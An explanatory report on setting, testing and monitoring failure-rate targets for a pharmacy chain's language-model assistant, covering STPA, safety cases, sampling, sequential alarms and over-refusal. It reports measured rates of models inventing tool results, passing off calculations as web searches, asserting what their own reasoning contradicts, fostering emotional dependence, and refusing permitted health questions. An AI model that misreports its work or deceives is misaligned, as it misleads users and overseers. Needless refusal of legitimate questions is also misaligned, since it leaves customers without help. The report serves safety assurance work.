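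In the personal presentation *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, General Motors researcher Ramesh highlights a new concept in ISO/PAS 8800, the insufficiency of a data set. A pharmacy could apply this concept by analysing an outdated leaflet as a cause of harm in its own right. Ramesh also notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 predate generative AI, and that the next version of ISO/PAS 8800 may cover language models. ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed a first part, on definitions and concepts, in February. Ramesh sees two possible approaches for language models. One is to make the human user fully responsible, which Ramesh calls hiding behind the human, and the other is to verify each output as the model produces it. The second looks more promising, because physicians in the simulation described earlier sent many faulty drafts unedited.

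### STPA: unsafe actions without probabilities

Khlaaf considers two more techniques necessary for complex systems: System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and safety cases. STPA, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For the assistant, the diagram would include the directors, the staff who maintain the leaflets, the model, the filter, the pharmacist and the customer.

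Next, the analysts check each control action, such as referring a customer to a pharmacist, for four ways it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The assistant answers a question about a newborn's dose itself |
| Taken when it causes danger | It sends a customer with signs of a stroke to the pharmacist instead of urgent care |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | It makes the referral after the customer has read a wrong dose and left |
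| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chat closes before a pharmacist picks it up |

Finally, they work out how each could happen and write a requirement that prevents it. For the last row, the chat must stay open until a pharmacist replies or the assistant gives the customer another contact. A long queue can cause this hazard without any component breaking, so a study of failure rates could easily miss it.

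STPA suits open-ended systems better than a list of bad outputs does, because the assistant can write endless sentences but takes only a few kinds of action, such as answering, asking, referring and refusing. The analysts still have to imagine the situations in which an action becomes unsafe, so they could miss the dog and the hidden tablets with this method too. The chain also can't use STPA to work out how often a hazard will occur or whether a fix is worth £60,000.

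*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) applies STPA to language models that support safety engineering. It identifies risks in how the models behave and in how people interact with them, and proposes validation practices and training for engineers. It calls for empirical research on whether these measures work.

### Safety cases: an argument with evidence

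A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, which the writer divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For wrong doses, the chain might argue as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant shows only doses that appear in a leaflet | Review and testing of the program that inserts them |
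| It picks the wrong leaflet entry in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 2,995 clean test conversations |
| Staff replace an outdated leaflet within a day | Records of past changes |
| Customers' questions resemble those in the test | Comparison with conversations from the pilot |

Only the second claim has a failure rate. The others would be hard to express as probabilities, but the rate means little if any of them is false. TR 5469 likewise places acceptance criteria within an overall argument, which it suggests setting out in an assurance case.

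A safety case can rely on a monitor instead of showing that the AI is reliable. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes arguing that if an AI component in a car fails without warning, a separate monitor that engineers can verify will detect the failure and put the car into a safe state. The chain could use that argument for doses, with a lookup program as the monitor and a handover to a pharmacist as the safe state. The argument doesn't work for a customer having a stroke, because blocking the answer leaves that person without help. For hazard B, the monitor would have to replace the blocked answer with instructions to call an ambulance.

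The people who write safety cases usually want approval and choose the evidence, so someone with nothing to gain should try to refute each claim, for example by looking for leaflets that stayed out of date for a month. A safety case also can't establish what "safe enough" means, so the chain still needs its judgement about tolerable harm.

### Where a number is defensible

A numeric target is most useful when failure can be defined in advance, enough demands can be tested, and next year's demands can be expected to resemble this year's. The hazards of the two example services differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

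| Hazard | Numeric target | Reason | What else the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stock information | Defensible | Demands are frequent, and the stock records settle what is correct | Nothing further |
| Wrong adult dose | Defensible | The leaflet settles what is correct, and a pilot supplies enough demands | A limit on how many customers one flaw can reach |
| Wrong child's dose | Defensible as a separate target | Failures are checkable, but most test questions have to be written for the purpose | Handover to a pharmacist until the test is complete |
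| Needless refusal of a dose question | Defensible | Refusals are common enough to count | A written rule on whether a referral counts as an answer |
| Refill without a prescription | Defensible for the software that blocks it | Ordinary software can check every request | Proof that no request bypasses the check |
| Emergency not sent to urgent care | Partly defensible | Real cases are rare, and customers describe them in many ways | STPA, and a default of urgent care when in doubt |
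| Suicidal user writing through a fictional character | Partly defensible | Judges will often disagree about whether a user is in danger | Review by clinicians, and a safety case |
| One flaw that harms many customers | Partly defensible | The average hides the size of the event | A separate limit on size, and gradual release |
| Uses that nobody listed | Misleading as a measured rate | Nobody can define the failures in advance | A narrow domain and a reserve in the risk allowance |
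| Deliberate extraction of dangerous instructions | Misleading | Attackers search for failures and share what works | A stated level of attacker, and limits on attempts and actions |

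## Monitoring the rates after release and revising the targets

The pharmacy chain's acceptance of version 1 for hazard A lasts six months and covers only customers whose questions resemble those in the pilot. During those months the chain has to check whether the assistant's failure rates hold, because tests before launch can't establish this. Live measurements can pick up changes in how people use a model, as OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.1. The figures for the assistant are again illustrative.

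### The monitoring loop

Each week, the chain draws a random sample of conversations, removes personal details, and has a judge mark the failures with the same rubric as in the acceptance test. It estimates each rate and compares it with the limit. It should decide before launch what it will do about each possible result, because a team under pressure will otherwise find reasons to wait. For hazard A, the plan might be:

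| What the chain finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The estimate is above 1 in 1,000, but chance could explain it | Reviews more conversations |
| Chance is an unlikely explanation | Tightens the filter and hands more dose questions to a pharmacist |
| The failures concern one medicine or one group of customers | Removes those questions from the service |
| The rate stays too high after a fix | Withdraws dose answers altogether |
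| A wrong dose seriously injures someone | Stops answering similar questions that day and investigates, whatever the rate |

Tightening the filter can push over-refusals above their own limit. Amazon Web Services' *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* recommends reconsidering the thresholds when criteria conflict, and recording the final figures with the reasons for them.

### What a small sample misses

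Suppose hazard A's failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, so that 40 customers a year get a dangerous answer instead of 20. If pharmacists review a random 5% of the 20,000 yearly demands, they read 1,000 conversations and can expect to find two failures a year instead of one. That change is hard to detect, because they would find two or more failures in about 26% of years even at the target rate, and one or none in 41% of years after the doubling. To keep false alarms below 5% of the years when the rate is on target, the chain would have to raise an alarm only after four failures were found in a year. That rule would catch the doubling in only 14% of years.

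Reading all 20,000 conversations would catch the doubling in almost every year, but would cost £60,000.

For emergencies, even complete review of live use can't confirm the failure rate within a reasonable time. The target for hazard B allows one failure a year, so a doubled rate would mean two failures instead of one. The chain has to rely on testing and on investigating each failure it finds.

### Sampling where failures are likely

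The chain can learn more from the same 1,000 reviews by focusing on conversations that are more likely to contain failures. Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 of the year's dose conversations as suspicious, and these contain three-quarters of the failures. Pharmacists read 600 of them and 400 of the other 19,000. In the 600 suspicious conversations, they would expect to find 9 failures at the target rate and 18 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at 15 failures would go off in about 4% of years when the rate is on target and in about 79% of years when it has doubled.

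To estimate the overall rate, the chain must correct for the uneven sampling. Each failure among the suspicious conversations counts as 1,000 / 600 = 1.67 failures, and each one among the rest as 19,000 / 400 = 47.5. Nine failures in the suspicious group and none among the rest give an estimate of 15 failures, or 0.75 in 1,000. A single additional failure among the rest would raise the estimate to 3.1 in 1,000.

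Large weights make estimates unstable. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses this by dividing the cases into groups and, within each group, sampling more heavily the cases most likely to be failures.

The service's own filter would be a poor choice of classifier, because it has already passed every wrong dose that reached a customer. Even a good classifier directs reviewers to familiar kinds of failure. If a new kind added 20 wrong doses a year among the conversations the classifier did not flag, the 400 reviews would probably miss all of them.

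Pinterest samples this way every day to find posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which favours posts with many views and high risk scores, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. For three policies, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. In a simulation, relying too heavily on the risk scores made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide.

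When an alert fires, Pinterest labels the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to experts before it accepts the rise as real. This is sensible when failures are rare, because a judge's false alarms push the estimate up. The pharmacy can't match Pinterest's sensitivity, though, because its assistant receives only 20,000 dose questions a year. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%.

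### Looking every week

If the chain runs a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) calls an alarm "anytime-valid" if its false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator looks.

The chain can build such an alarm for hazard A from a running score that starts at 1. After each reviewed demand, it multiplies the score by

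probability of that result if the failure rate is 2 in 1,000 / probability of that result if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

A failure doubles the score, and a safe answer multiplies it by 0.998 / 0.999, which lowers it by about a tenth of a percent. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most 1 in 20, even if the chain checks the score after every conversation.

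The test allows the chain to check the results repeatedly, but it can be slow to raise an alarm. At a failure rate of 2 in 1,000, it raises one after about 8,400 reviewed demands on average. Reaching that number takes five months if the chain reviews every demand and more than eight years if it reviews 5%. If the failure rate jumped to 1 in 100, the test would raise an alarm after about 550 reviewed demands.

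A good record also delays the alarm. After a year of complete review with exactly 20 failures, the score would be about 0.002, and a doubling of the failure rate would then take about another 14 months to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as detecting a change that happens at an unknown time. One simple method resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that earlier successes don't delay the detection of new failures. With this method a false alarm will eventually occur, and the chain has to choose how many years it wants between false alarms.

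*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a paper on reusing stored answers for similar questions, tested two change detectors on recorded customer-service messages. One compared eight successive batches with the earlier rate. The other was the Page-Hinkley test, which processed the results one at a time and added up their deviations from the baseline. Both detected a shift in messages to Comcast a little past the halfway point, and neither raised a false alarm for Amazon, where the rate was stable. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two data sets and no live messages.

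### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services, uses an error budget to act on failure rates. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the error budget is the other 0.1%. Engineers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability.

A yearly failure budget suits wrong stock information. The target of 1 in 100 allows 1,000 wrong answers a year, or about 83 a month, and the chain can count them automatically by comparing answers with its stock records. If a new feature causes 60 wrong answers in its first week, the team withdraws it. Needless refusals of dose questions can also have a budget, set by their 2% ceiling at 400 a year, because each one costs the chain only £3 for a handover.

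An error budget is wrong for missed emergencies. A team that reached November without missing an emergency would have its whole budget left and could use it to justify a risky release. An ALARP duty forbids that, because it applies even within the limit. The remaining budget would also be a poor measure of the underlying rate, since a service exactly on target would miss at least one emergency in 63% of years and none in the rest. Wrong doses need the same caution, because the chain can't tell in advance which ones will injure someone.

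### Refusals that nobody reports

Customers who get a needless refusal usually try elsewhere without complaining, so the chain has to look for these refusals itself. Zhao warns that user feedback is selective, and Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between users' reports and the measured share of violating posts.

Needless refusals are much easier to find than wrong doses. At the 2% ceiling, a random sample of 1,000 dose conversations contains about 20 of them, so a doubling to 40 would be hard to miss. When the filter blocks an answer, the chain can store it, and a pharmacist can later decide whether it was safe to send. A judge has to identify refusals by the model, because a polite paragraph about consulting a professional may contain nothing useful. The chain can also look for customers who rephrase the same question or leave straight after a reply. People who have given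 up on the assistant won't appear in any sample, so an unexplained fall in the number of dose questions deserves attention too.

Published refusal rates can be misleadingly low. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's filters against attempts to extract dangerous information, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Because refusals cluster, a medicines assistant with the same overall rate could be refusing up to 2.5% of dose questions, which is above the ceiling.

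### Rates from live traffic

Few companies publish failure rates from actual use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) came close in October of that year.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
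| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The middle columns describe how often the demands arise, not how often ChatGPT fails on them. The last column gives a relative improvement without a starting rate, so a reader can't work out how many people received a bad response. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Its clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. The newsletter Platformer expressed hope for updated data within six months to a year.

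OpenAI's researchers published absolute failure rates in July 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model graded the last response in each. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
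| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |

The newer model did better on self-harm and worse on the other five. The model may not be the only cause, because the typical failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Users' habits and OpenAI's system prompt also changed in that time.

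The rate of 3.7 in 100,000 is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with self-harm. If 50 in 100,000 messages still showed signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI had estimated in October, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help in about 7% of those cases. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months and use different definitions, and grading errors could account for part of the 7%.

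A pharmacy can't adopt these rates because the sample excluded business accounts and all traffic from the API, which most deployers would use. It also left out conversations that included attachments and those of users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

### A filter that Anthropic loosened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with the conservative filters described earlier, and said it aimed to reduce their false positives later. Developers criticised the filters. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the filters.

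Anthropic changed the limit on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Users should notice the difference mostly in everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, which pharmacy customers also ask. Axios reported that by September some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

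Starting with a strict filter and loosening it later is reasonable when a needless refusal does little harm, because the deployer can learn from real traffic before accepting more risk. It would be a bad approach for customers who are running out of a sedative, since a refusal can injure them. A fall in interventions doesn't show how many more harmful answers get through, so the deployer should measure the rates of both needless refusals and harmful answers before and after loosening the filter.

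### Changes that void earlier evidence

A developer's update can change a language model's failure rates at a pharmacy that has changed nothing itself. Zhao cites research showing that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. Zhao also distinguishes changes in the service from changes in how it is used and how assessors measure it. Each kind of change undermines a different part of the evidence.

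| Change | Evidence the chain loses | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All failure rates, including the filter's miss rate, since the new model makes different errors | Repeat the full test |
| System prompt | Rates of harmful output and over-refusal | Retest both |
| Leaflets or retrieval | Results for the affected medicines | Retest those, or everything if the search method changed |
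| Filter | Its miss rate and its false blocks | Run stored good and bad answers through the new filter, then retest the whole service |
| User group | The mix of questions behind the average | Measure the new mix, reweight the old results, and test any new kinds of question |
| Judge or rubric | Comparisons with earlier rates | Have the old and new judges grade the same conversations |

Before switching to a new model, the chain can test it by replaying recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to the customer's last message, has the new model write the next response, and judges that response. Williams and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's models. Where a failure rate later changed by at least half, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of disallowed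 content that both methods measured.

Replays predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. In the worst case, they predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and live environments, so the chain should replay conversations through its complete service, with the leaflets and stock lookup connected.

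A pharmacy chain with no records yet could start from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replaying these conversations predicted live rates to within a factor of about three on average. WildChat would contain few questions like those pharmacy customers ask, so the chain could use it to find a model's general faults but not to estimate its rate of wrong doses.

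### When to change the target itself

The target for hazard A depends on assumptions that the chain can correct with data from live use. Suppose pharmacists' follow-up calls show that 20% of customers act on a wrong answer without checking, twice the assumed share. The chain then has to tighten the target to 1 in 2,000 and run a new test, because the old one supported only 1 in 1,000. A safer model at the same price is also a reason to tighten the target.

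Loosening the target should be harder than tightening it. The chain might loosen it if the calls showed that fewer customers act on wrong answers than it had assumed, and if the people it consulted on the original limit saw that evidence first. It should not loosen the target just because the assistant has missed it.
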